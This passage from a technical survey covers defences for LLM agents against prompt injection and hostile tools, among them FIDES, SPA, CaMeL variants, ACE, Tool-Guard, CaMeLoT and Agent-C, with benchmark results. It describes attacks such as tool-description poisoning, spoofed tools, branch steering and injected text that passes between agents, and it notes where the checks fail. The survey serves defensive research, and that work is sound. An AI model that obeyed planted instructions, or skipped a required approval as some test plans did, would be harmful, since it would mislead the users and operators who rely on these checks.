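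Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. The right tool calls depend on the emails' contents. The planner can ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, read it and, if it is yes, have that model extract the details into a second variable for the calendar tool. The answer is untrusted, but an attacker can do little with one bit. FIDES therefore allows rules based on how much information a value can carry, so a rule can accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text.

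Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After correcting cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without rules, and none on FIDES with rules. The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules | FIDES, rules |
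|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding results in variables recovers much of the task completion lost to the rules, except in travel. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no secret is leaked, so there was little to recover, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Today's models are much stronger than either, so these percentages are better evidence about the design than about the completion rates an operator would see now.

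The labels in the experiment were also very convenient, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject lines but showed the amounts as trusted, and GPT-4o changed the password because one amount was large. This broke no rule, but a stranger who sends the user money also chooses the amount, so a real bank probably should not treat it as trusted.

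When a rule blocks a call, the agent can ask a person. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, can ask the user to vouch for the data instead of approving each call. For an email listing ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the number of human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. However, a user who vouches for a long email may have missed a line that a stranger added.

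### SPA: one planning call per request

SPA, a system Girrens and Wang released in August 2026, is for agents that keep results between requests. It calls the planner exactly once per request, and the planner must return a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, consulting the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching on a condition and looping over a list. The language has no arithmetic or text templates, so a checker can determine which values reach which calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had called for such a language, arguing that several features of Python make plans hard to analyse before they run.

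SPA checks the whole plan before it runs any tool. Each value has a secrecy level $S$ and a trust level $I$. If the levels form a simple ladder, a step with inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ gets

$$S = \max(S_0, S(x_1), \ldots, S(x_n)) \qquad I = \min(I_0, I(x_1), \ldots, I(x_n))$$

where $S_0$ and $I_0$ are the levels of the user's request, adjusted for any conditions and loops that the step sits inside. The step may call a tool $f$ only if

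$$S \le S_f \quad \text{and} \quad I \ge I_f$$

where $S_f$ is the highest secrecy the tool may receive and $I_f$ the lowest trust it accepts. If one call fails this check, SPA rejects the entire plan. It does not ask for a better one, because a planner that could keep trying might eventually find an unsafe plan that passes. SPA is more lenient about text for the user, where it blanks out the forbidden items and shows the rest.

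SPA treats stored results the same way, keeping each value apart from its label and from a short description that the planner wrote before the tool ran. When the user asks the agent to pay an invoice it saved the day before, the planner's input shows that a stored invoice exists and which fields it has, but not what they contain, so an instruction hidden in the invoice never reaches the planner. The plan can retrieve the account number, but the number keeps its untrusted label, and a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects it.

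To test this, Girrens and Wang built AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five requests, with later requests relying on the results of earlier ones. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and made 949 attack runs on AgentDojo in each configuration.

| Benchmark | Label checks | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
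| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |

The 0.2% overstates the danger because it includes two travel runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the right result in 89.9% of the cases where the earlier request had stored one, even though the stored results were hidden.

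The label checks removed only four successful attacks on AgentDojo, a small benefit for a loss of 24 percentage points of utility. The benchmark probably understates that benefit, because its attacks consist of injected instructions, which a fixed plan already ignores, so they rarely test what the labels are for. Showing stored results to the planner, with the checks off, raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo-MQ only to 0.6%, but Girrens and Wang accept that the benchmark is a weak test of delayed attacks. The label checks would matter much more against an attacker who simply put a false account number in an invoice.

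### Why SPA rejects legitimate tasks

With label checks on, SPA rejected the plan in about 53% of AgentDojo runs, usually because an untrusted result would have reached a tool that requires trusted input. Very often the user wants the agent to use untrusted data this way, for example to pay an invoice. Genuine and forged invoices carry the same label, so a rule that blocks payment of forged invoices also blocks payment of genuine ones.

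Some of the rejections come from SPA's particular rules. SPA gives each tool one trust requirement for all its arguments. If a messaging tool requires trusted input, SPA refuses to send a summary of a web page, even to a trusted recipient, although the worst result would be a misleading message. FIDES can require a trusted recipient and still accept an untrusted message body. Conditions and loops cause more rejections. If a plan branches on something in an email, SPA treats every call inside the branch as untrusted, even when the user supplied all its arguments. SPA also checks both branches before the run, so it rejects a plan with a forbidden call in a branch that would never have run.

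Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each argument, using finer labels, and endorsing particular values after an explicit check. The first two would help with the web page summary. Paying a stranger's invoice needs endorsement or a person's approval, because the account number really is untrusted.

### Endorsement and the limits of the proofs

Garby and colleagues' programming language, the LLMbda calculus, makes it possible to say exactly what endorsement gives up. Let $\mu(o)$ and $\nu(o)$ be the probabilities that two runs differing only in untrusted input end in outcome $o$, looking only at what the labels mark as trusted. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish and others stop at a failed check. If the program endorses nothing, there is a single function $\omega$ such that

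$$\mu(o) \le \omega(o), \quad \nu(o) \le \omega(o) \quad \text{for every } o, \qquad \sum_o \omega(o) \le 1$$

Roughly, untrusted input can stop a run but cannot redirect it. Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart the two runs can be:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o |\mu(o) - \nu(o)| \le \frac{d_\mu + d_\nu}{2}$$

where $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ are the probabilities of not finishing. If both are 10%, an attacker can shift the probability of a trusted outcome by at most ten percentage points. If every run finishes, the attacker cannot shift it at all.

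Suppose the agent sorts an incoming email into one of eight categories and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The category comes from the email, so it is untrusted, and the mail tool rejects it. The program can endorse the category after checking that it is one of the eight. The sender can then influence which category appears (three bits of information) but cannot write the subject line. Without the check, endorsement would let any text through. Once the value is endorsed, with or without the check, the theorem no longer protects trusted outcomes from it. Secrets are still protected, because Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data cannot release anything labelled secret.

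Their own agent, Randori, lets the planner write endorsements into its program before it reads anything untrusted. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 attempts at the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with rules, although Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's rules. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Forbidding endorsement blocks this attack but also blocks legitimate files. With Qwen3.7-plus, it reduced completed attempts from 36 to 30.

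CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. A variable can reveal a secret because the program skipped an instruction that would have changed it, but CaMeL updates labels only on the branch that the program takes. CaMeL also treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into a longer text. Finally, it retries failed plans outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so each retry can leak one bit of information about whether a rule blocked the last attempt. Randori avoids this leak by retrying on simulated tools until its program works, and only then using the real ones.

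| Design | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| f-secure | Untrusted data cannot change the probability of any sequence of steps | Honest tools and correct labels; it does not cover the values in the steps |
| CaMeL | Calls stay within the program that the planner wrote from the request, and each call passes its tool's rule | Complete rules for each tool, and an interpreter that misses no dependency |
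| FIDES | Secret data does not flow directly to places where the rules forbid it | Correct labels and trusted tool descriptions; an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes |
| LLMbda calculus | Untrusted data can affect trusted outcomes only by stopping the run | No endorsement of that data, and tools that label their results and check their inputs |
| SPA | Every call in a plan passes the secrecy and trust checks before any tool runs | The operator's labels and the limits set for each tool |

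All five depend on somebody labelling the data correctly or writing the right rules, and no theorem can supply that.

### Agents that use a screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies plan-first design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, which seem poorly suited to it. The planner writes one large branching program before the first screenshot is taken. At each point, the program queries a quarantined vision model about what is on the screen, tests the answer against an expected condition, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and follows the matching branch. These programs average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each program handles contingencies that a given run never needs.

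Foerster and colleagues tested this design on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. It kept up to 57% of the performance of the leading models they tested and improved some small open models by up to 19%. Scores rose when they allowed several independent plans and counted a task as solved if any of them worked, but a deployed agent would need some way to tell which plan worked.

The main remaining weakness is what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker who controls part of a web page can deceive the vision model about what is on the screen, so that the program takes a branch the attacker prefers. Planning integrity is intact, because the planner wrote that branch. Rules about tool calls help much less here than they do with email, because the same kind of click may close a notice or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot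 with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm the first one's answer, but both checks have known ways to fail.

### Agents that call other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues (October 2026) found that several agents, each protected by CaMeL, can form an unprotected system. In their demonstration, one agent read job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The coordinator's program put a summary of the database results into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planner read text that an attacker had planted in the database and added an email to an outsider. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what the agents can be asked to do, any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool is vulnerable to this attack.

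The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate inputs. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps out anything derived from a tool result. The other carries data, which keeps its labels and is hidden from the receiving planner. The table shows attack success rates on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
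|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks without any defence, so the benchmark can hardly show whether the design helps newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran every test without rules on data, so the zero results apply to control flow and not to false values. Because multi-CaMeL uses CaMeL's interpreter, it has the same gap with skipped branches.

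The utility results are more encouraging. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Better planners seem to anticipate more of what a run will need. In both versions, most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent needed a call that nobody could have known about until a tool returned its result, and the plan had no place for it.

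## Choosing tools whose descriptions may be hostile

A planner that never sees tool results still has to know which tools exist. CaMeL's planner reads the tool descriptions along with the user's request, then writes its program. If an attacker wrote one of those descriptions, locking the plan afterwards doesn't help, because the interpreter will run a bad program as written.

An agent chooses among tools by reading their names, descriptions and schemas, without seeing their code. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) points out that the agent sees only the message a call returns, not what happens during the call. A hostile tool can therefore do the job it advertises and also do something harmful without the agent seeing it.

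Suppose the agent that messages Bob has two messaging tools, one of which belongs to an attacker. If the planner picks the attacker's tool, the last line of its program calls that tool and the attacker gets the message. This happens even though nobody has posted anything hostile in the channel, and Bob's address is correct and passes every rule about its origin. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) notes that descriptions also guide how an agent fills in a call's arguments. A hostile description can therefore corrupt data flow too.

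A hostile tool description can cause harm even if the agent never calls that tool. In an attack that *Think Twice Before You Act* calls cross-tool description poisoning, the attacker uses the description of a minor tool, such as a weather service, to make the planner call a legitimate but dangerous one, such as a tool that sends money. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 10.3% of cases, and in 19.6% when the attacker controlled the descriptions of frequently used tools.

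### Weak and strong threat models

Li and colleagues distinguish two threat models. In the weak one, the attacker controls a tool's code, and so its results, but the tool's description and schema are honest. In the strong one, the attacker also controls the description and schema. The weak model is reasonable for a company that writes its own tools, but much less so for one that installs tools from a public marketplace.

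The table gives their assessment of which threat models ACE and two earlier designs cover.

| Attacker's aim | IsolateGPT | f-secure | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the plan | Weak only | Weak only | Weak and strong |
| Change the run | Neither | Weak only | Weak and strong |
| Stop the run | Neither | Weak only | Weak and strong |
| Leak private data | Depends on the user's decisions | Neither | Weak and strong |

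This is a judgement by ACE's developers about what each system is designed to prevent, not a measurement. It also seems generous to f-secure, whose developers exclude attacks that only make something fail.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem in IsolateGPT with a fare-calculating task. A hostile tool description made the planner leave out the legitimate tool, so the user saw only the attacker's fare. In another attack, the hostile tool's output made the system report the legitimate tool's fare as $85 instead of $54.

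### How far a description can bias the choice

A tool's selection rate is the share of requests for which the agent calls it. If five tools are equally good, an unbiased agent would call each about 20% of the time.

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how far a tool's provider could raise this rate. Their attacker sells a tool in an online marketplace and can change its name and description but not its schema. The attacker can also see the competing tools, usage statistics and a sample of users' requests. The experiment covered ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five suitable tools and 100 requests for each task. One defence had the agent's model paraphrase every description in neutral language before choosing a tool. The table shows average selection rates for the attacker's tool, in percent.

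| Model | No attack | Attack | Attack, with paraphrasing | Attack adapted to paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.1 | 81.6 | 48.6 | 59.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 18.9 | 73.6 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 32.7 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 48.6 | 30.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 33.9 | 27.2 | 34.4 |

The attack figures use the best of several attempts for each tool, which makes the attack look slightly more effective than it is. Still, an attacker who saw neither the requests nor the competing tools reached about 60%, compared with about 80% for one who saw both.

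Paraphrasing helped every model, but most of the benefit disappeared once the attacker adapted to it. Paraphrasing also doesn't change the tools' names, which affect selection. Two identical tools whose names differed only in a number were selected at very different rates. Sneh and colleagues also tried filtering out descriptions that a language model finds improbable, but this failed because the hostile descriptions looked as ordinary as the honest ones.

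The attacker in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026) has much less access. This attacker openly publishes a tool meant to replace one particular honest tool, knowing nothing about the target agent's model, its users' requests or the exact set of tools it has. Llama 3.3 70B, the model the attacker had prepared on, chose the hostile tool in about 88% of cases on each of two benchmarks when it had 10 tools to choose from, and in 80% when it had 20. On GPT-5 and three Qwen models, which the attacker had not used, the rate ranged from 74% to 92%, with GPT-5 the highest. A fairer baseline for these rates is 50% rather than zero, because an agent that chose at random between the honest tool and an equally plausible copy would pick the copy half the time.

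Dai, Sun and Tao tried five detectors on these descriptions, and none flagged more than 4.25% of them. People did little better when asked to rank six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least (6), giving the hostile one an average rank of 4.00 and the honest one 4.03. Some applications show the user a tool's description and ask for approval before a call, but this result suggests such a prompt would seldom stop the attack.

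*ContextLeak* (2026) reports that text-based detectors miss such tools because the detectors generally look for openly malicious instructions or suspicious wording. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) describes a similar weakness in defences against prompt injection, since a description can change which tool looks best without giving the agent any instructions. In *ContextLeak*'s experiments, models trained to resist attacks were often worse at choosing among honest tools.

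### What happens after the choice

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces attacks through to the harm they caused. The attacker runs a malicious MCP server, controls everything about its tools, and can plant text in outside sources the agent reads, but does not control the model or the user's request. Across 2,000 attack instances and ten models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, the average attack success rate was 40.35%.

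The benchmark does not report selection rates, but some of its results put a lower limit on them. In these tests, an attack succeeded only if the agent chose the hostile tool and then did what the attacker wanted. Attacks using a tool whose name resembled a legitimate tool's succeeded 14.6% of the time on average. Attacks using promotional descriptions succeeded between 30.4% and 42.5% of the time, depending on the intended harm.

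GPT-5 obeyed instructions planted in a tool's results at most 1.3% of the time, but it obeyed instructions in tool descriptions 49% of the time, which suggests that it gave descriptions far more authority. GPT-4o-mini showed the reverse pattern, with rates of at least 65% for results and 2.6% for descriptions. When a tool simply had a promotional description and a parameter it didn't need, GPT-5 chose that tool and supplied the argument in 86% of cases. Teaching a model to ignore planted instructions does not help much against such a tool, because there is no instruction to ignore.

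Zhang and colleagues tested one defence, a classifier called MCIP that looks for risky behaviour in the agent's interactions with its tools. It reduced the average attack success rate to 28.7%, but the share of users' tasks completed under attack also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%. Some of this drop occurred because the classifier blocked an argument that was unnecessary for the task but required by the tool, so the call failed.

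GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may choose tools better. But no model can determine from a plausible description alone whether the tool's code matches it.

### Isolating suspicious calls

Tool-Guard, the defence in *Think Twice Before You Act*, is for agents that plan one call at a time. Before each call, a language model that has not seen the tool descriptions checks that the call fits the user's request and that its arguments come from the request or earlier results. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a separate list. The planner then plans twice, once with each list's descriptions, so a poisoned description on one list cannot influence calls to tools on the other.

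On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this defence kept the success rate of cross-tool attacks to about 2% or less, even when the attacker knew how it worked. It used roughly 1.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) and took 3.7 times as long. The separate lists mainly help the agent complete its tasks. With the checks alone, attacks succeeded no more often, but the agent completed only 55.7% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 72.2% when it used both the lists and the checks.

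Tool-Guard probably offers much less protection against a tool that only attracts calls to itself. A call to the attacker's messaging tool fits the request, and Bob's address comes from a legitimate source, so the call should pass both checks.

### How ACE builds a plan

ACE's planner writes its plan without reading any tool descriptions. Its name stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a file to John, and the installed tools handle files, email and arithmetic. ACE then proceeds as follows:

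1. **Plan with abstract tools.** A model reads the request and invents the tools it would like to have, here a file reader and an email sender. Each has a name, a description, and types for its arguments and result, but no code. The model then writes a program that uses them, in a restricted form of Python.
2. **Match them to installed tools.** ACE discards installed tools whose descriptions are too unlike the abstract ones. A second model decides which of the rest could do each job and, if necessary, converts between their argument formats.
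3. **Verify the information flow.** ACE checks each candidate plan against rules about which tools may receive which data, and rejects plans that break them.
4. **Execute in isolation.** A conventional program runs the plan and starts each tool in its own container, a restricted environment with only the permissions the tool needs. Tools cannot communicate directly, and each result must have the type the plan expects.

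In step 2, the model judges each pair of one abstract tool and one installed tool separately. A hostile description therefore cannot bias the model against a competing tool, as one did in IsolateGPT, but it can still exaggerate what its own tool does.

When several tools match, ACE prefers the plan that needs fewer privileges. Li and colleagues define a plan's risk set $R$ as all the privileges its tools require, such as access to files or the network. ACE prefers plan $Y$ to plan $X$ only if

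$$R(Y) \subsetneq R(X)$$

which means that $Y$ needs some of the privileges $X$ needs and no others. ACE breaks ties at random. Developers declare the privileges their tools require, so an attacker could win the comparison by asking for very little. The container then holds the tool to those privileges, but a messaging tool needs only network access to send a message to the wrong person.

In step 3, ACE checks secrecy labels across the whole plan before running anything, as SPA does. Its labels name kinds of secret, such as "medical" or "financial". If the user's bank details carry the label "financial" and the email tool may receive only "personal" data, ACE rejects the plan. ACE gives a tool's result every label that the tool may receive, because the tool may have used any secret it had access to. A loop might send out an empty variable and then load the bank details into it, which would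 leak them on the second pass. ACE catches this by repeating its analysis until the labels stop changing.

ACE's check relies on the user to label every data source, including the request, and cannot detect a leak from an unlabeled source. Li and colleagues also do not prove that the analysis is sound, and they suggest replacing Python with a purpose-built language in future work.

### ACE's results and gaps

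ACE withstood all three attacks that Li and colleagues used against IsolateGPT. When the hostile fare tool returned text instead of a number, ACE reported a type error for that tool and still showed the honest fare. When the hostile tool's description was written to exclude its competitor, ACE called both tools and showed both fares. But the request in these tests named both tools. If the user had only asked for the fare, ACE might well have invented a single fare calculator, found that both tools matched it, and chosen the attacker's.

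On InjecAgent, ACE called none of the attackers' tools in 1,054 cases. On Agent Security Bench, a similar benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it called them in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues do not count these three as security failures because the attacker's tool suited the user's task and the injected text did not influence the choice. Both benchmarks put the attack in a tool's results, so they provide little evidence about the strong threat model. The three calls do show how ACE could come to call a spoofed tool that looks like a good match for the task. Li and colleagues do not report testing the matching step against descriptions like those in *ToolTweak*.

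They measured utility more realistically on LangChain's tool-usage tasks, which check the final answer as well as the calls.

| Models | One tool, called repeatedly | 26 tools | Database questions with 17 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 80% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 80% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o to plan, o3-mini to match | 100% | 80% | 66.7% |

ACE may have to compare every abstract tool with every installed one, so costs rise with the number of tools. With GPT-4.1, the average request cost $0.01 in the one-tool tasks and $0.27 in the 26-tool tasks. The 26-tool tasks took 21 seconds on average, while IsolateGPT reports 127 seconds with 13 tools.

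An abstract tool may also match no installed tool, because the planner has to guess what kinds of tools exist. On InjecAgent, ACE with GPT-4o matched the right tool in 84.3% of cases, and 99.1% of those runs finished without an error, so nearly all its failures came from matching. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the match rate was only 66.6%. The operator can help by giving the planner a general description of the agent's environment, which must not include text copied from the tools.

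A dishonest tool can still do harm once ACE has matched it. A false fare passes the type check if it is a number. An email tool needs the message and network access to send email, so it can also send a copy to the attacker. Li and colleagues also exclude attacks that break out of a container or infer secrets from the computer's behaviour.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can begin with the list of approved tools and confirm that only those tools are visible to the planner. If the list has only one tool for each job, the planner cannot choose a spoofed competitor instead. The reviewer should also check whether each tool needs all the arguments it requests. Requests for unnecessary arguments were the most successful attack in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, working 76.5% of the time on average.

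Approval should apply to a particular version of a tool. As Dai, Sun and Tao note, a provider can change a previously harmless tool without clearly telling its users. The operator can store the approved name, description and schema, and refuse to load the tool if any of them changes. If the tool runs on the operator's own computers, the operator can also pin the code version. A remote server's owner can replace the code without changing the description, so for remote tools this check covers only what the planner reads.

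When several tools do the same job, the reviewer can measure how often the agent picks each one. The reviewer gives the agent the same requests several times, first with the original descriptions, then with neutral paraphrases, and then with neutral names as well. The order of the tools should be random each time, because Sneh and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 strongly preferred whichever tool came first. If the agent picks a tool much less often once its wording is neutral, the original description was probably doing more than stating what the tool does.

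Small differences may be chance. For a true selection rate $s$ and $n$ independent requests, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

If a tool is selected for 20% of 100 requests, the standard error is 4 percentage points. A rise to 25% could therefore be chance, but a rise to 50% needs an explanation. The cause could be an attack or an honest provider's clearer description, so the reviewer still has to look at what the tool does.

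## Checking the rules before and during a run

Once an operator has written the rules and approved the tools, a program can check the whole plan against the rules before any tool runs, or check each call as the agent proposes it.

| | Whole plan, before the run | Each call, during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the checker can see | Every call the plan could make, on every branch | The calls already made and the one proposed |
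| Values it can see | Only where each value would come from | The actual arguments and earlier results |
| A missing duty, such as never closing a ticket | Visible in the plan | Certain only when the session ends |
| Cost of a violation | Another attempt at planning | All the work so far, and perhaps effects that somebody must undo |

Nikolaou and colleagues use an agent that handles security alerts to show how checking a plan before a run can save work. The agent analyses an alert, confirms which computer is affected and isolates that computer from the network. Company policy requires the incident response team to approve any isolation first. If the plan has no approval step, a monitor will detect the omission only when the agent tries to isolate the computer, after a possibly long analysis. A checker that reads the plan detects it before the analysis starts. The planner has to write a new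 plan in both cases, but the early check saves the work the agent would have done before trying to isolate the computer. A false alarm from the early check usually causes one unnecessary round of planning.

An operator can check an agent's plan only if the agent commits to one. With an ordinary looping agent, the operator can inspect only the next call, and so must rely on a monitor.

### Searching every path through a plan

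CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues released in September 2026, adds a check to CaMeL between planning and execution. CaMeL's planner writes its plan as a short program. CaMeLoT turns this program into a finite-state model, with one state for each point in the program and an arrow for each step that could come next. It labels the states with the tool the plan calls there, the tools it has already called, and whether each argument comes from a trusted source. A conventional program called a model checker then searches the finite-state model for a path that breaks a rule.

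An LTL formula describes a single trace, but a plan with branches allows many. CaMeLoT's rules therefore use computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic that puts $\mathbf{A}$ ("on every path") or $\mathbf{E}$ ("on some path") in front of each temporal operator:

- $\mathbf{AG}\,p$ means that $p$ holds at every point on every path.
- $\mathbf{AF}\,p$ means that every path reaches a point where $p$ holds.
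- $\mathbf{EF}\,p$ means that at least one path does.

For example, this rule requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it creates:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\mathit{create} \rightarrow \mathbf{AF}(\mathit{resolve} \lor \mathit{escalate}))$$

The "some path" operators are useful for conditional requests. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to look through recent transactions and change the password if any of them seem suspicious. The agent should not change the password on every path, but a plan that can never change it is wrong. The rule for this task is

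$$\mathbf{AG}(\mathit{transactions} \rightarrow \mathbf{EF}\,\mathit{changePassword})$$

which requires the password change to remain possible after the agent has read the transactions. No formula about a single trace can express this, because the run may never take the path in question.

### The messaging plan, checked

Suppose the operator requires every direct message to have a trusted recipient:

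$$\mathbf{AG}(\mathit{send} \rightarrow \mathit{recipientTrusted})$$

CaMeLoT ranks sources from most to least trusted: text the planner wrote into the plan, values from the user's request, results of untrusted tools, and output of the quarantined model. A value made from several others gets the label of the least trusted one. For the plan to message Bob, the check goes as follows:

1. The model begins in a state where the plan has called nothing.
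2. The plan reads the channel, and CaMeLoT labels the posts untrusted.
3. The plan asks the quarantined model for Bob's address. The address gets the lowest label.
4. The plan sends the message to that address. In this state $\mathit{send}$ is true and $\mathit{recipientTrusted}$ is false, so the rule fails.

The model checker returns the path from step 1 to step 4 as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes the path and the broken rule in ordinary language and prompts the planner for a new plan. It repeats the check until a plan passes or the planner runs out of attempts.

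No tool has run yet, so the feedback contains nothing from the channel, and a hostile post cannot influence the repair. For the same reason, CaMeLoT rejects the plan even if every post is honest. The planner can repair the plan only if it has a trusted source for the address, such as a company directory.

With repeated attempts, the planner may also eventually find an unsafe plan that passes, which is why SPA rules them out. This can happen in CaMeLoT wherever the rules have a gap.

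### Loops and branches

The model has to be finite, but a loop may run any number of times, so CaMeLoT allows the model to either repeat the loop or exit at each pass. It also ignores branch conditions and treats both sides as possible. The model then contains every path the real program could take, plus some it could not, and these extra paths can make a safe plan fail the check.

Suppose the policy forbids the agent to isolate a computer until it has confirmed one. The user names two computers, and the plan confirms both in a loop before isolating them. The loop always runs twice in practice, but CaMeLoT's model of the plan includes a path that skips the loop and reaches the isolation step with nothing confirmed, so CaMeLoT rejects the plan. The planner could fix this by writing the two confirmations as separate steps.

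Branches can cause the same problem. A plan might include the step "if the case is urgent, request approval" and later the step "if the case is urgent, isolate the computer". The real program takes both branches or neither, but the model also includes a path that skips the approval and still isolates the computer.

A duty that comes after a loop can also go unmet. Unless the model includes the assumption that loops end, it contains a path that repeats the loop forever and never reaches the duty.

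For rules about every path, these errors can only cause a good plan to be rejected, since a plan that passes in the larger model also passes in the real program. But a bad plan can pass an $\mathbf{EF}$ rule. The password rule, for example, could pass because of a path that exists only in the model, even if the plan's condition for changing the password can never be true.

### What CaMeLoT caught

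Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL's own checks, which happen during the run. They could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as CTL rules. The other six depend on facts that are unknown before the run, such as who can read a shared file.

CaMeL and CaMeLoT were then run on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan passed both systems' checks but did not do what the user asked. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, passing 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeLoT alone passed nine plans, mostly because CaMeL blocked them over runtime facts. CaMeLoT alone blocked seven, six of them for office tasks. Repair was switched off except to replace unsupported code, so the experiment did not measure how often the planner can fix a rejected plan.

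A second experiment used seven rules for the security-alert agent and seven unsafe plans, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because Nikolaou and colleagues had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT also caught all four bad plans that a model wrote in response to requests such as "skip approval because time is short".

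The approval rule only requires the plan to request approval before isolating a computer, not to receive it. The sample safe plan requests approval and then isolates the computer without checking the answer. If approval is refused, the agent will still isolate the computer unless the approval tool itself stops the run. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so it cannot distinguish a granted request from a refused one. The plan could branch on the answer, but the model would drop the condition, so a monitor should check the answer during the run.

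CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A model picks requirements from a fixed list of types, such as "this call must happen" or "only these side effects are allowed", and ordinary code converts them to CTL. On 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the model picked exactly the right set of required actions. These rules can catch a plan that is safe but useless, though an incorrect rule could block a good plan.

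### Agent-C: checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a monitor they released in December 2025. Its main rules require one call to come before or after another:

$$\text{Before:}\quad \forall t\,\big(T_t = P \rightarrow \exists t' < t\,(T_{t'} = Q \land \phi)\big)$$

$$\text{After:}\quad \forall t\,\big(T_t = P \rightarrow \exists t' > t\,(T_{t'} = Q \land \phi)\big)$$

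Here $T_t$ is the tool the agent calls at step $t$, and $\phi$ is a condition that links the two calls. For example, a shop's agent must find the customer's user ID before looking up an order. In this case, $\phi$ requires that the ID lookup succeeded and that the order exists and belongs to this customer. Without the ownership requirement, the agent could look up anyone's orders after identifying one customer.

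The trace may not show who owns an order, so Agent-C also reads the shop's database, using read-only functions that the tool's developer supplies. It assumes that no other program changes the database in the meantime.

Each call goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a call, and Agent-C looks up any database facts that the rules need.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
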